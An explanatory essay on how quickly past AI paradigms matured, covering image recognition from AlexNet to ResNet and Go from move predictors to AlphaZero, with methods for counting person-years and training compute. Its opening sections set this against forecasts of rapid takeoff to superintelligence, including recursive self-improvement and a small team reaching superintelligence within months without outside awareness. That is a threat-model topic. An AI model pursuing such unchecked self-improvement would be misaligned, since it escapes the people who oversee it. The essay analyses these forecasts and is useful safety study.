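# How fast small teams have matured AI breakthroughs, and what that implies for rapid takeoff

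## What counts as maturing an AI paradigm, and how is its speed measured?

Forecasts of *takeoff* depend on how much more work a new way of building artificial intelligence (AI) needs, after it first works, to reach a mature form. Takeoff is the passage from AI of modest general ability to *superintelligence*, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans in essentially all intellectual work. If little work remains once a method shows promise, a small group could make that passage in months, with hardly anyone else aware of it. If a great deal remains, it will take many people several years, and the rest of the world will see the intermediate systems.

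Since 2012, image recognition, the board game Go and language models have each gone from a first success to a standard form, and the "reasoning" models that appeared in 2024 are on a similar path. One can roughly count the years, people and computing power each took, which offers some evidence of how fast paradigms mature.

### Where the clock starts and stops

All of these systems rely on neural networks, which are programs that pass numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to the sum, and passes the result on. The weights are the network's *parameters*, and a large network has billions of them. A computer sets them through *training*. It runs a batch of examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce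 the error. It repeats this with further batches, often for weeks.

A *paradigm* is a basic way of building AI systems that many later systems share. Examples include deep convolutional networks, which scan every part of an image for the same small patterns, and transformers, a 2017 design that computes how much each word in a text bears on the others. Engineers can add layers, change the data or improve the training procedure within the same paradigm.

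Maturation time starts at the *first working demonstration*, the first public result showing that a new method does something its rivals cannot. It ends at the *mature form*, the version that later work treats as the standard. People go on improving a method for years after it becomes standard, so any choice of endpoint needs a reason.

Elapsed time is the easiest measure to take, but also the easiest to distort, because it depends on the starting date chosen. AlexNet, the convolutional network that established the paradigm's reputation in image recognition, dates from September 2012, and ResNet, a much deeper successor, followed a little over three years later, in December 2015. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI systems, also lists a convolutional network for reading postal codes that Bell Laboratories produced in 1989. Counting from that network, the same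 paradigm took twenty-six years to reach ResNet. It is reasonable to start in 2012 because the older network did not beat its rivals at recognising ordinary photographs, but that choice is a matter of judgement.

The choice of starting point matters just as much in forecasts. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a future brain-like paradigm to need perhaps 0–30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence. He counts only from when the new method is doing something impressive that looks like a step towards general intelligence, and he thinks getting to that point takes most of the work. Someone who counted from an earlier, less impressive demonstration could agree with him about everything and still give a much larger number.

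Publication dates also lag behind the work. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes, when matching companies' spending to their models, that the spending occurs several months before a model's release. This lag doesn't affect the measured time to maturity if it is the same for the first result and the mature system. But if a company publishes its first result immediately and holds back the mature system for half a year, the method will seem to have matured more slowly than it did.

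### Counting people

Calendar time does not distinguish three people from three thousand. For that the usual unit is the *person-year*, one person working full time for one year:

person-years = average headcount × years

A team that grows steadily from 4 people to 12 over eighteen months has an average headcount of 8 and puts in 8 × 1.5 = 12 person-years of work.

Companies rarely publish headcounts for a single project, so outsiders tend to count the authors on the paper instead. This is a poor measure of effort, and it can be wrong in either direction. It often leaves out people who keep the computers running, write the general-purpose software, label data or manage the budget, and it counts someone who helped for a month the same as someone who did nothing else for two years. For example, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), a survey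 of how much computation AI systems have used, has six authors but credits its dataset to nine people, those six and three others. One of the six did part of the work on a summer fellowship. A reader who knew only the number of authors and the publication date could not tell whether the project took one person-year or five. The gap could be far wider for a large industrial project, and I know of no standard correction for it.

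Even a perfect headcount would leave out the earlier work a team builds on. Small teams can look so productive partly because they use published methods and free software that took other people person-years to develop.

### Counting computation

The third measure is *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, roughly one addition or multiplication. Analysts have two ways of estimating it. One starts from the hardware:

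training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

A chip's peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for how many operations it can perform per second. Real training runs fall well short of it, largely because the chips spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, puts typical utilisation (the share of peak speed achieved) in large runs at 30–50%. It gives the example of ImageGPT, an image-generating network that OpenAI trained in 2020 with about 2,500 chip-days on chips with a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second. At 86,400 seconds per day and 30% utilisation, the total is about 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

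The other way starts from the network and its data. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more. This gives a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

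The European Commission (2025) uses the rule in its guidelines for the AI Act, which places extra duties on the developers of the largest models. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, the Commission calculates 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The rule fits networks that use every parameter to process every token. Convolutional networks reuse the same parameters across an image, so Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* recommends counting connections instead.

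*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 estimates and found that the two approaches differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is good agreement for quantities that span many powers of ten. Missing information causes larger errors. Epoch AI gives its best-documented figures a margin of a factor of 3 either way, less certain ones a factor of 10, and the most speculative a factor of about 31. GPT-4 is in the last group because Epoch had to rely on second-hand reports. A threefold error matters little if a mature system used a thousand times more compute than the first demonstration, but it may make the comparison worthless if the system used only five times more.

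Estimates of training compute also depend on what is counted. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing games against itself, a method called *self-play*. According to Erben and colleagues, choosing each move in those games took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP, while training the network on that move took about 10¹¹. Leaving out the games would therefore shrink the estimate by a factor of around 500. Erben and colleagues would include them because they were the training data and the program had to generate them during training. I think that's right, but some published figures for game-playing systems may not follow the same convention.

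A larger omission is that nearly every published figure covers only the final training run, which produced the released version. Epoch AI distinguishes this run from the experimental or "derisking" runs that prepare for it. The European Commission likewise lets developers leave out exploratory research and failed experiments whose results they discard. Leaving these out is reasonable for a regulator estimating how powerful a model might be, but less so for measuring what it took to develop the method, since failed experiments are a large part of that effort.

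Denain and Wu estimated the size of the gap for three companies. Final training runs made up 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. Over roughly the following year, the shares were 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. Taken at face value, the whole research effort cost between about four and ten times as much as the final runs. These are shares of spending, and the final runs' share of FLOP is probably higher because experiments leave chips idle more often. The totals also cover everything a company was researching at the time, including work on models it had yet to release, so they do not isolate the cost of maturing one method. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about a single video model; without that model, the share drops to about 12%.

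A small team that has to discover what works needs far more compute than the final run uses. If someone else has already published the answer, or merely shown that the result is possible, the team might need little more than the final run's compute.

### Better methods or more compute

A system may improve greatly between its first demonstration and its mature form because its makers found better methods or because they trained it with more compute. The distinction matters to forecasters because a small team can find better methods but usually cannot acquire a data centre.

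An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter describes the usual way to separate the contribution of better methods from that of scale. Researchers compare how much compute each method needs to reach the same level of performance. If the old method needs 100 units and the new one needs 20, the *algorithmic efficiency gain* is 5. Multiplying this gain by the compute actually used gives the *effective compute*. If the new method also gets four times the compute the old one had, it should perform as well as the old method would have with twenty times as much, with a factor of 5 from better methods and 4 from scale.

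In practice, better training data also lowers the compute that a system needs, and the essay suggests that much of what people have called algorithmic progress may be progress in data. One way to improve the data is distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

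Credit is even harder to assign when gains are *scale-dependent*, meaning that they grow with compute. In one experiment the essay describes, the transformer's advantage over an older type of network rose from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute increased about thirtyfold. The larger gain required both the idea and the scale, so the credit can't be divided cleanly between them. A team that could run only small experiments might have seen a modest improvement and moved on.

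Scale also grows regardless of a particular method's merits. Sevilla and colleagues found that the training compute of notable AI systems doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months from then until 2022. At the second rate, compute doubles six times in three years, a 64-fold increase. A paradigm that matured over those three years would have gained that much compute just by following the trend.

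### Effort and difficulty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, put the speed of a takeoff into a simple formula. In plain words:

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". Benthall (2017) notes in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a critique of Bostrom's argument, that Bostrom gives no units for any of the quantities. Without units, the formula can organise the disagreement but cannot produce a date. Bostrom's labels for the outcomes can also mislead, because he reserves "fast" for a takeoff of minutes to days and calls one of months or years "moderate" (*Superintelligence 6*, an online summary of his discussion). In the forecasts discussed here, a rapid takeoff lasts months or a few years, which mostly falls in Bostrom's "moderate" category.

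The best-known route to a rapid takeoff is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI improves AI, so that each gain speeds the next. The effort term in the formula then grows with the system's intelligence. Benthall writes the rate of improvement as (*αI* + *β*) ÷ *k*, where *I* is the system's intelligence, *αI* is the system's own effort, *β* is the constant effort of human researchers, and *k* is a fixed difficulty. This gives exponential growth. But if difficulty also rises linearly with *I*, because the easy discoveries come first, effort and difficulty grow together, so the rate levels off at a constant and there is no explosion. Whether the feedback loop leads to an explosion therefore depends on how quickly improvement gets harder.

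A rapid takeoff doesn't require the loop either. Byrnes points out that forecasters reach similar speeds from opposite assumptions about difficulty and effort. Forecasts in which today's language models lead to superintelligence, including the scenario *AI 2027*, assume that the difficulty is high and rising steeply, and that the effort, much of it from AI, rises even faster. Byrnes assumes that under the right paradigm the difficulty is low from the start, so an ordinary amount of human effort would be enough.

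Case histories are mainly evidence about difficulty. For a finished case, one can estimate difficulty by comparing the effort, in person-years and compute, with the improvement it produced. The estimate is an average over one period of a paradigm's development, usually on a narrow task, and it will look too low wherever the team relied on other people's earlier work. Progress from there to superintelligence may not be equally hard. Still, Byrnes's forecast depends on the difficulty. The histories are much less informative about effort under recursive self-improvement, because human researchers supplied nearly all the effort in the older cases.

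## How did image recognition get from AlexNet to ResNet in about three years?

Image recognition is the best documented of these cases, because an annual contest scored every team on the same photographs. The contest used ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 the organisers gave each team about 1.2 million training photographs from 1,000 categories, then asked them to label a separate set whose correct labels were kept secret. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) sets out the rules and gives every team's results up to 2014.

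The main measure was the *top-5 error*, the share of test photographs for which the correct label is not among a program's five best guesses. Allowing five guesses makes sense because a photograph may show several objects but has only one label.

The contest's winning error was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, and both winners used image features that engineers had designed by hand. In September 2012 AlexNet's error was 16.4% using only the contest's own training photographs, or 15.3% with extra ones from ImageNet. The runner-up's error was 26.2%, so AlexNet won by about ten points, about four times the previous year's improvement.

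### What AlexNet added to older work

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). It had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Training it took five to six days on two GTX 580s, graphics processing units (GPUs) made for video games.

A single such network had an error rate of 18.2%. The team reduced this to 16.4% by averaging the predictions of five similar networks (an *ensemble*). Training the five one after another on the same two chips would have taken about four weeks, which a university group could still manage.

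AlexNet's basic design was old. By the mid-1990s, banks were using successors of Bell Laboratories' postal-code network to read cheques. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, a history of the period, finds few architectural differences between those networks and AlexNet. The largest difference was size. A well-known 1998 version of the earlier network had seven layers but only 60,000 parameters, and Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet used about 170,000 times as much training compute as that version.

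Researchers had trained neural networks on GPUs before AlexNet. Hinton's group used GPUs for speech recognition in 2009, and in 2011 the Swiss institute IDSIA trained convolutional networks on four GPUs to recognise handwritten digits and traffic signs. The largest of those networks took about a ninth of AlexNet's compute.

The Toronto team's own contribution was making it possible to train a much larger network on ordinary photographs. They wrote very fast GPU code for convolutions and split the network across two chips because it did not fit in one chip's three gigabytes of memory. Each unit applied the rule max(0, *x*), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. In a small test, a network with this rule learned six times faster than one with the traditional smooth curve.

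With so many parameters, the network could easily *overfit*, memorising its training photographs instead of learning patterns that carry over to new ones. The team countered this partly with *dropout*, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, so that no unit can depend on specific other units. Hinton's laboratory had introduced dropout only months earlier, and other researchers had already used the max(0, *x*) rule.

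The training data had also taken years to assemble. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began planning ImageNet in 2007. Her group calculated that labelling the images with student help would take more than 18 years. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, cut the time to two years, with three people looking at each image. At two seconds per look, checking 14 million images three times would take about 12 person-years, not counting the rejected images.

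In an epilogue to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton called the dataset "the essential missing ingredient". The figure of three people and one week of training therefore covers only the last stage of a long effort, but it is still the right figure for testing a forecast like Byrnes's, which also starts from that stage.

### From eight layers to thirty

The first step after AlexNet was to work out why it performed so well. Nobody could say, so the only way to improve it was trial and error. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) of New York University presented a method for tracing a unit's activity back to the pixels that caused it.

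Zeiler and Fergus first rebuilt AlexNet and came within 0.1 percentage points of its published error. Their images then showed two faults in the early layers. The first layer detected very fine and very coarse patterns but few in between, and it moved across the photograph in steps large enough to distort the second layer's input. They shrank the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 pixels to 7 × 7 and cut the step from four pixels to two.

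The corrected network, now known as ZFNet, took about twelve days to train on a single GTX 580, and an ensemble reached 14.8% error. Zeiler entered the 2013 contest under the name Clarifai and won with 11.7%, using the same visualisation method to choose the networks.

At Oxford, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) next tested the effect of depth in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, adding layers while holding the rest of the design fixed. To keep this feasible, they used only small filters, almost all 3 × 3. Three 3 × 3 layers in a row cover the same patch of the image as one 7 × 7 layer but need only 27 weights for every 49 in the larger one.

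Simonyan and Zisserman found that error fell as they increased their network's depth from 11 layers to 19, then levelled off. The deeper versions were hard to start training, so they initialised some of the layers with weights from the finished 11-layer network. Each network took two to three weeks to train on four Titan Black GPUs. Their entry in the 2014 ImageNet competition, known as VGG after their research group, had an error rate of 7.3%.

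VGG came second that year to Google's GoogLeNet, which had an error rate of 6.7%. *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu et al., 2014) had nine authors, seven of them at Google. They wanted to limit computation, because doubling the number of filters in two consecutive layers quadruples the arithmetic between them.

Their solution was a module that applies filters of several sizes side by side. A 1 × 1 layer first condenses the input to the larger filters, which reduces the total computation. GoogLeNet had 22 layers but only a twelfth of AlexNet's parameters. According to the 2019 survey *Advancements in Image Classification using Convolutional Neural Network*, Google trained the network on ordinary processors with an in-house system called DistBelief.

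Training networks much deeper than this was difficult because the error signal passes backwards through every layer and can shrink or grow at each one. It may reach the early layers too weak or too erratic to guide them. Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google addressed this in *Batch Normalization* (2015). During training, their method rescales each unit's outputs over the current batch of images to a standard average and spread, which keeps signals within a workable range from layer to layer.

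In February 2015, an ensemble of Google's networks with batch normalisation, up to about thirty layers deep, reached an error rate of 4.82%. The same month, a Microsoft team reached 4.94%, helped by a better way of setting the initial weights.

Both of these systems narrowly beat the error rate of a trained human ten months before ResNet did. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which puts that rate at about 5%, incorrectly credits ResNet with being the first to beat it.

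### The residual connection

Even with batch normalisation, adding layers eventually made networks worse. Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun at Microsoft called this the *degradation problem*. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, their December 2015 paper introducing ResNet, analysed the problem and proposed a solution.

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) begins with a thought experiment. A trained 18-layer network would give exactly the same answers if it had 16 more layers that passed their input on unchanged, so the best possible 34-layer network must fit the training photographs at least as well as the 18-layer one. In practice, the 34-layer network had a higher error even on the training photographs. The training procedure was failing to find a good solution that existed. Overfitting could not explain the higher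 error, since an overfitted network does well on its training data.

Their remedy was to make "pass the input on unchanged" the easy default. They grouped the layers into blocks of two or three and added each block's input to its output:

*y* = *F*(*x*) + *x*

Here *x* is the block's input, a set of numbers, *F*(*x*) is what the layers inside compute from it, and *y* is the block's output. The added *x* is the *residual connection*. If the ideal output is the same as the input, training only has to push the layers' weights towards zero, so that *F*(*x*) = 0. If it differs slightly, the layers need to learn only the difference. For example, to turn 2.0 into 2.1, *F* has to produce 0.1. The addition needs no new parameters and almost no extra arithmetic.

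Kaiming He and colleagues trained plain and residual networks that were otherwise identical. The table gives the share of photographs for which each network's top prediction was wrong, a stricter measure than top-5 error.

| Network | 18 layers | 34 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 27.94% | 28.54% |
| Residual | 27.88% | 25.03% |

At 18 layers, the connection made almost no difference to accuracy, although the residual network trained faster. Going from 18 to 34 layers made the plain network less accurate, even with three times as much training, but made the residual network nearly three points more accurate. On a smaller set of images, a 110-layer plain network had an error rate above 60%, compared with 6.43% for the residual version.

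The benefit of depth had a limit. A residual network with 1,202 layers trained without difficulty but did worse on new images than the 110-layer one, probably because it was too large for that dataset.

Kaiming He's team won the 2015 contest with an ensemble of six residual networks, the deepest of which had 152 layers, and an error rate of 3.57%. They do not report the hardware or training time for these networks. Their other experiments ran on two or eight GPUs, and they limited training time for the deepest networks by using a type of block that required less computation.

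### Time, compute and error

AlexNet and ResNet are 38 months apart. The table below combines Epoch AI's compute estimates with the test errors of each team's ensemble.

| System | Date | Authors | Compute for one network (FLOP) | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 3, Toronto | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | 16.4% |
| ZFNet | November 2013 | 2, New York University | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ | 14.8% |
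| VGG, 19 layers | September 2014 | 2, Oxford | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 7.3% |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 9, mostly Google | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 6.7% |
| Batch normalisation | February 2015 | 2, Google | no estimate | 4.82% |
| ResNet, 152 layers | December 2015 | 4, Microsoft | 1.0 × 10¹⁹ | 3.57% |

The ResNet estimate is easy to check. Passing one photograph through the 152-layer network takes 11.3 billion multiply-add pairs, or 22.6 billion FLOP, and working backwards to adjust the weights brings the total to roughly three times that. Kaiming He and colleagues trained the network for up to 600,000 steps with 256 photographs in each, or 154 million passes. Multiplying the compute per photograph by the number of passes gives 1.04 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

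Training compute for one network therefore rose about 21-fold, while the error fell by a factor of 4.6. Comparing whole ensembles gives a similar compute ratio, since AlexNet's had five networks and ResNet's had six. The rise was less than the general trend for the period. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled about every six months, which would have meant more than 80-fold growth in 38 months.

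VGG already used slightly more compute than ResNet did fifteen months later. From AlexNet to VGG, the error rate fell by a factor of 2.2, with about 23 times the compute and a better design. From VGG to ResNet, it halved again with no increase in compute per network. The contest's data had not changed since 2012, so nearly half of the total improvement, measured in ratios, came from better methods alone.

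GoogLeNet's result suggests that the true share was higher. It beat VGG in the contest with about three times AlexNet's compute per network. The compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy eventually fell 44-fold. But these figures leave out the experiments behind each design, and faster chips let every team run more of them.

### Who did the work

The six papers behind the table name 21 different people. If every author spent a full year on each paper, the total would be 22 person-years, within Byrnes's range of 0–30 for a future paradigm. This is probably an overestimate, since Simonyan and Zisserman also published a video-recognition system in 2014.

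But the 22 person-years cover only the papers that are remembered. The contest drew 24 teams in 2013 and 36 in 2014, and Russakovsky and colleagues name well over a hundred contributors to the 2014 entries. Nearly all of the 2014 teams used convolutional networks, but seven of them, using only the contest's own photographs, did worse than AlexNet had two years before. A published method did not guarantee progress, and nobody could have picked the successful teams in advance, so counting only the winners' work understates the effort the search took.

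The successful teams also relied heavily on one another. Krizhevsky and his co-authors released their GPU code, and Zeiler and Fergus based theirs on the same implementation. Simonyan and Zisserman published their two best trained VGG networks, which they had built on Caffe, free software by Yangqing Jia, who was at Berkeley in 2013 and on Google's winning team in 2014. GoogLeNet's 1 × 1 layers came from a group at the National University of Singapore. Kaiming He and colleagues started from VGG's small filters when designing ResNet and put Google's batch normalisation after every convolutional layer.

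Under these conditions, four people at Microsoft cut their error rate from 8.1% in the 2014 contest, where they came third, to 4.94% the following February and 3.57% in December. Their first paper on these networks appeared in June 2014, so if all four worked full time from then until December 2015, they put in about six person-years. If they had worked in secret and without their competitors' papers, they would also have had to discover batch normalisation and the lessons of VGG themselves.

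ResNet was not far ahead of its competition either. Eight days before the ResNet paper, *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) presented a successor to GoogLeNet with an error of 5.6% for a single network using one view of each photograph. A single 152-layer ResNet had an error of 5.71% when averaging ten views of each, and 4.49% with more elaborate testing. Another group had independently published "highway networks", which also carry a layer's input past it but use adjustable gates to control how much gets through. Without the Microsoft team, the field would probably have reached similar accuracy within months.

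### Whether ResNet was the end

Error kept falling after 2015. SENet won the 2017 contest with an error of 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, and the organisers then retired the classification task. Measuring to 2017 instead of 2015 would make the period five years rather than three.

ResNet is the better endpoint because it removed the main obstacle to making networks deeper and other researchers quickly adopted it as a component. When He and colleagues replaced VGG with a 101-layer ResNet in an otherwise unchanged system for locating objects, the system's score on a standard test rose from 21.2 to 27.2. By February 2016 Google had combined residual connections with its own modules, and DeepMind later used residual blocks in AlphaGo Zero.

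Vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words, later overtook convolutional networks at large scale. Training Google's ViT-G/14, from June 2021, took about 5.8 × 10²² FLOP on 2,048 chips, nearly 6,000 times as much compute as ResNet-152. Transformers also have residual connections around their layers, so that part of ResNet stayed in use after convolutions lost their dominance. The 38 months cover the time convolutional networks took to become a reliable standard tool. Reaching the best image recognition of 2021 took more than five further years, a different architecture and far more compute.

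## How did about a dozen people get from a Go move predictor to AlphaZero?

A single group did most of the work in Go, whereas in image recognition many teams competed and several laboratories produced the best results. Between December 2014 and December 2017, researchers at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, went from a network that guessed an expert's next move to AlphaZero. That program learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) from the rules alone and beat a leading program in each. This took about as long as the 38 months between AlexNet and ResNet, but used far more computing power.

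Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, compared with 35 moves and 80 turns in chess, so a program cannot check every continuation. Programmers also had no reliable formula for telling who is ahead in an unfinished game, as they did for chess. Before AlphaGo, the best programs played like strong amateurs.

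### From predicting moves to beating professionals

The timeline can start in December 2014, when two groups separately published convolutional networks that predicted expert Go players' moves. Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey wrote one of the papers. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, wrote the other with Chris Maddison, Aja Huang and David Silver. According to the reporter Billy Hurley in *Where does AlphaGo go now?*, Silver and Huang had started DeepMind's Go project in 2013, and Maddison joined them in 2014.

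*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the first AlphaGo paper, compares its program with both of these networks. Clark and Storkey's network predicted the expert's move 44.4% of the time, the best figure from any outside group. But both networks played poorly when they simply chose the likeliest move without looking ahead. Maddison's won 11% of its games against Pachi, a free program of amateur strength, and Clark and Storkey's won 12% against the slightly weaker Fuego. The new networks were better than their rivals at predicting moves but still much worse at playing Go, so December 2014 is an early date to start counting from.

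AlphaGo extended the move predictor in three stages. The team first trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, which raised its accuracy to 57.0%. They then improved a copy of this network through *reinforcement learning*, which means learning from rewards. The copy played against earlier versions of itself, and after each game the team adjusted it to make the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy beat the original in more than 80% of games, and beat Pachi in 85% without looking ahead.

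The third stage produced a second network that estimated who would win from a given position. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share the same outcome. They fixed this by generating 30 million new games and taking one position from each.

In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind announced the result in late January 2016, so for more than three months hardly anyone outside the company knew that a program could beat a professional. Later versions followed quickly, and the table gives their results, ratings and the chips they used while playing. A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a chip that Google designed for neural networks.

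| Version | Date | Result | Elo | Chips used in play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 5–0 against Fan Hui | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 4–1 against Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | December 2016 to January 2017 | 60–0 online against top professionals | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero (40 days' training) | October 2017 | 89–11 against Master | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
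| AlphaZero | December 2017 | 60–40 against AlphaGo Zero after 3 days' training | not in the same tournament | 4 TPUs |

*Elo* is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result. If the stronger player is *d* points ahead, its expected share of wins is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over Master predicts 87 wins in 100, close to the 89 it won.

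### Searching with two estimates

All of these programs choose moves by *Monte Carlo tree search*, which dates from 2006. The program samples promising continuations and spends more time on those that turn out well. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, recalls how strange this seemed to researchers used to chess programs, because the search deliberately leaves moves out. Older Go programs evaluated a position with *rollouts*, which are fast, partly random games played from that position to the end.

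AlphaGo's networks improved the search in two ways. A *policy* estimate gives each legal move a probability, so the search can concentrate on a few plausible moves. A *value* estimate predicts the winner, so the search can stop after several moves without playing the game out.

The search consists of many simulations, each of which follows one line of play from the current position. At every step, the program picks the move with the highest value of

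*Q* + *k* × *P* × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + *N*)

Here *Q* is the average result of earlier simulations that tried the move, *P* is the policy's probability for it, *N* is the number of times the search has tried it, "total visits" is the number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and *k* is a constant. The second term favours moves with a high *P* that the search has rarely tried.

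Suppose that *k* is 1 and that only two moves are worth considering. The search has tried the first move 30 times, with *P* = 0.5 and *Q* = 0.50. It has tried the second move 3 times, with *P* = 0.2 and *Q* = 0.45. The first move scores 0.50 + 0.09 = 0.59, and the second scores 0.45 + 0.29 = 0.74. The program therefore tries the second move next, even though its average result so far is lower.

When a simulation reaches a new position, the program evaluates it and updates the averages for every move that led there. After the last simulation, it plays the move it has tried most often. AlphaGo's evaluation gave equal weight to the value network's estimate and the result of a rollout. The version that combined them won at least 95% of its games against versions that used only one of the two.

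### The self-play loop

In AlphaGo, search was mainly a way to play better once training was over. In AlphaGo Zero, search also supplied the training data. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a loop that starts with a network whose parameters are random:

1. The program plays games against itself, running a search of 1,600 simulations before each move.
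2. For every position, it stores the share of simulations that went to each move and, once the game ends, who won.
3. It adjusts the network so that its policy comes closer to the search's choices and its value estimate comes closer to the actual result.
4. It plays further games with the improved network.

The loop works because search picks better moves than the network does alone. At the end of training, AlphaGo Zero's network had an Elo of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. Learning to imitate the search gives the network some of that extra strength without the extra computation, so the next round of search starts from a better network.

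The adjustment in step 3 reduces a quantity called the *loss*:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − *π* · log *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the network's value estimate *v* and the result *z*, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network predicted 0.4 and the player won, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities *p* with the search's probabilities *π*. If the search divides its simulations 70:30 between two moves and the network gives them 50:50, this term is 0.69. It falls to its minimum, 0.61, when the network also gives 70:30. The last term, whose constant *c* was 0.0001, slightly penalizes large parameters (*θ*) to discourage overfitting.

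### What each version removed

Most of the progress after 2015 came from removing parts of the system. The first AlphaGo needed human games, two separate networks, rollouts and *handcrafted features*, which are facts about the position that programmers chose to calculate for the network. These features had only helped a little. The 2015 network predicted 57.0% of expert moves with them and 55.7% with only the stones and recent moves as input.

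AlphaGo Lee kept this design but used larger networks. DeepMind also trained its value network on games that the full program had played with search, and repeated this several times, which was a first step towards the loop. AlphaGo Master, which played online under a pseudonym at the end of 2016, already used the loop and a single combined network, but it still learned from human games first and kept the handcrafted features and rollouts. The central method was therefore working about two years after the first move predictors, and about ten months before DeepMind published it.

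AlphaGo Zero dropped the remaining human material, according to DeepMind's announcement (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). To see whether human games would have helped, the team trained an identical network on them. That network predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught version was beating it within 24 hours.

To measure how much the network's design mattered, the team also trained four networks on the same set of games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional layers with residual blocks, the main component of ResNet, added over 600 Elo points. Combining the policy and value networks added about another 600. For comparison, the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points. The residual blocks came almost ready-made from Microsoft's image-recognition team.

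AlphaGo Zero still depended on Go in two smaller ways. It turned each training position into eight, because a Go position has the same value when the board is rotated or reflected, and it assumed that every game ends in a win or a loss. Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed both features for AlphaZero, which they described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). They also stopped tuning the search separately for each game, and no longer required a new network to win at least 55% of a 400-game match against the previous best before it could generate games.

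AlphaZero used nearly the same settings for chess, shogi and Go. It overtook the chess program Stockfish after 4 hours of training, the shogi program Elmo in under 2 hours and the Go program AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours. It lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, even though it examined about 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

The changes in AlphaZero made the method more general, but it seems to have overtaken AlphaGo Lee sooner because it used more chips. It took 8 hours, while AlphaGo Zero had taken 36. At its average pace, AlphaGo Zero would have played about 2.5 million games in those 36 hours, with 1,600 simulations per move. AlphaZero would have played about 4.9 million in its 8 hours, with 800 per move. If the games were of similar length, the total amount of search was almost the same.

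### The training curve

In AlphaGo Zero's first training run, a network with 20 residual blocks went from random moves to above AlphaGo Lee's Elo rating of 3,739 in a day and a half. After three days, at the end of the run, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none under the same conditions as AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol.

The second run used 40 blocks and lasted 40 days. It reached Master's level of 4,858 points after about 21 days and finished at 5,185. The last 327 points took about as long as the climb from random play to Master's level. Extrapolating from the first two days would have greatly overestimated the progress made in the remaining 38.

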